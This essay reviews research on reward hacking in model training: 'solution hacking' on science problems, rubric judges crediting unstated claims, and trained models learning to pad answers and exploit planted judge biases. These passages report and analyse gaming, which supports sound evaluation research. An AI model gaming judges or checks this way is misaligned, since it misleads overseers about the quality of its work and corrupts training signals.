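Guessing an answer and checking it can be good reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models do this badly on science problems. They call it *solution hacking* when a model reaches a correct answer by using a search, a guess or a remembered formula in place of the step the problem was meant to test. Trying possible roots of an equation is fine if the method is acceptable and the test is conclusive. Recalling a chemical compound and confirming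 only that it fits one observation is a hack, because other compounds might fit too.

This definition combines two complaints, that a solution demonstrates the intended skill poorly and that it gives poor reason to believe the answer. Only the first applies to the paper's problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer is right. The second complaint applies to the guess about the compound.

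A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems as hacks, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On the competition and expert problems, the share of correct answers that were flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

Experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions as a check on the panel. The panel missed 39% of the hacks they found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow for the lower ones. With those error rates, the panel would undercount hacks only if the true share were above about 30%. (The 2.2% for textbook problems suggests that it raises fewer false alarms on easy questions.)

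The team then told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instruction, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were correct and had no flagged shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. So about 5 of the 8 points of lost accuracy came from answers with flagged shortcuts, and the other 3 from answers the panel considered sound.

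### Giving the unchecked part to a judge

A language model usually judges the claims that no lookup covers, often with a rubric. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these failures by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

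To find the judge's mistakes, a panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured how many the whole panel rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

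About a third of the mistakes involved giving credit for something the response never stated. A judge that makes this mistake could read "a competitor opened in March" and "sales fell 12%" and give credit for an argument connecting them, even if the response never made one.

Judging without the rubric reveals its failures. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

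In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Such rubrics encourage padding, as does counting supported claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights would fix this. Their whole comparison also relies on language models as judges.

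Comparing the training judge with a stronger one won't reveal this problem if both use the same rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks how often a stronger judge rejects criteria that the training judge accepted, which measures only the training judge's errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also focus on the judge, planting known biases in it. Gupta and Joshi report that models learned to exploit six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

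### The case for an imperfect judge

Defenders of this approach reply that an imperfect judge is better than none. In the programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the untrained model scored 0.487, and training with real tests raised its score to a peak of 0.900. Training with the larger of two language-model judges achieved about 93% of that gain, and training with the smaller one achieved about half. The rubric scorer was also imperfect, yet it reduced miracle steps.

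*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical model of training with a checker that makes random errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, learning goes in the right direction as long as the checker accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and the difference between the two rates sets the speed. For Qwen3-4B judging its own olympiad solutions, figures from Xu and colleagues imply a difference of only about 0.12, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. On this theory, even that judge should help, though slowly. But the theory doesn't cover a judge's consistent errors, which a model can learn to exploit.

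Real judges are not always accurate enough for training to help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The results from Mahmoud and colleagues depend on the measure. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain late in training but still finished better than it started. When the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model in all four main runs.

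In each of these studies, researchers could tell whether the judge was good enough to help by comparing it with something more reliable, such as real tests, an answer key or a panel of stronger models. For a claim like "so the competitor caused the fall", there may be nothing more reliable than the judge, in which case nobody can measure whether it accepts good explanations more often than bad ones.
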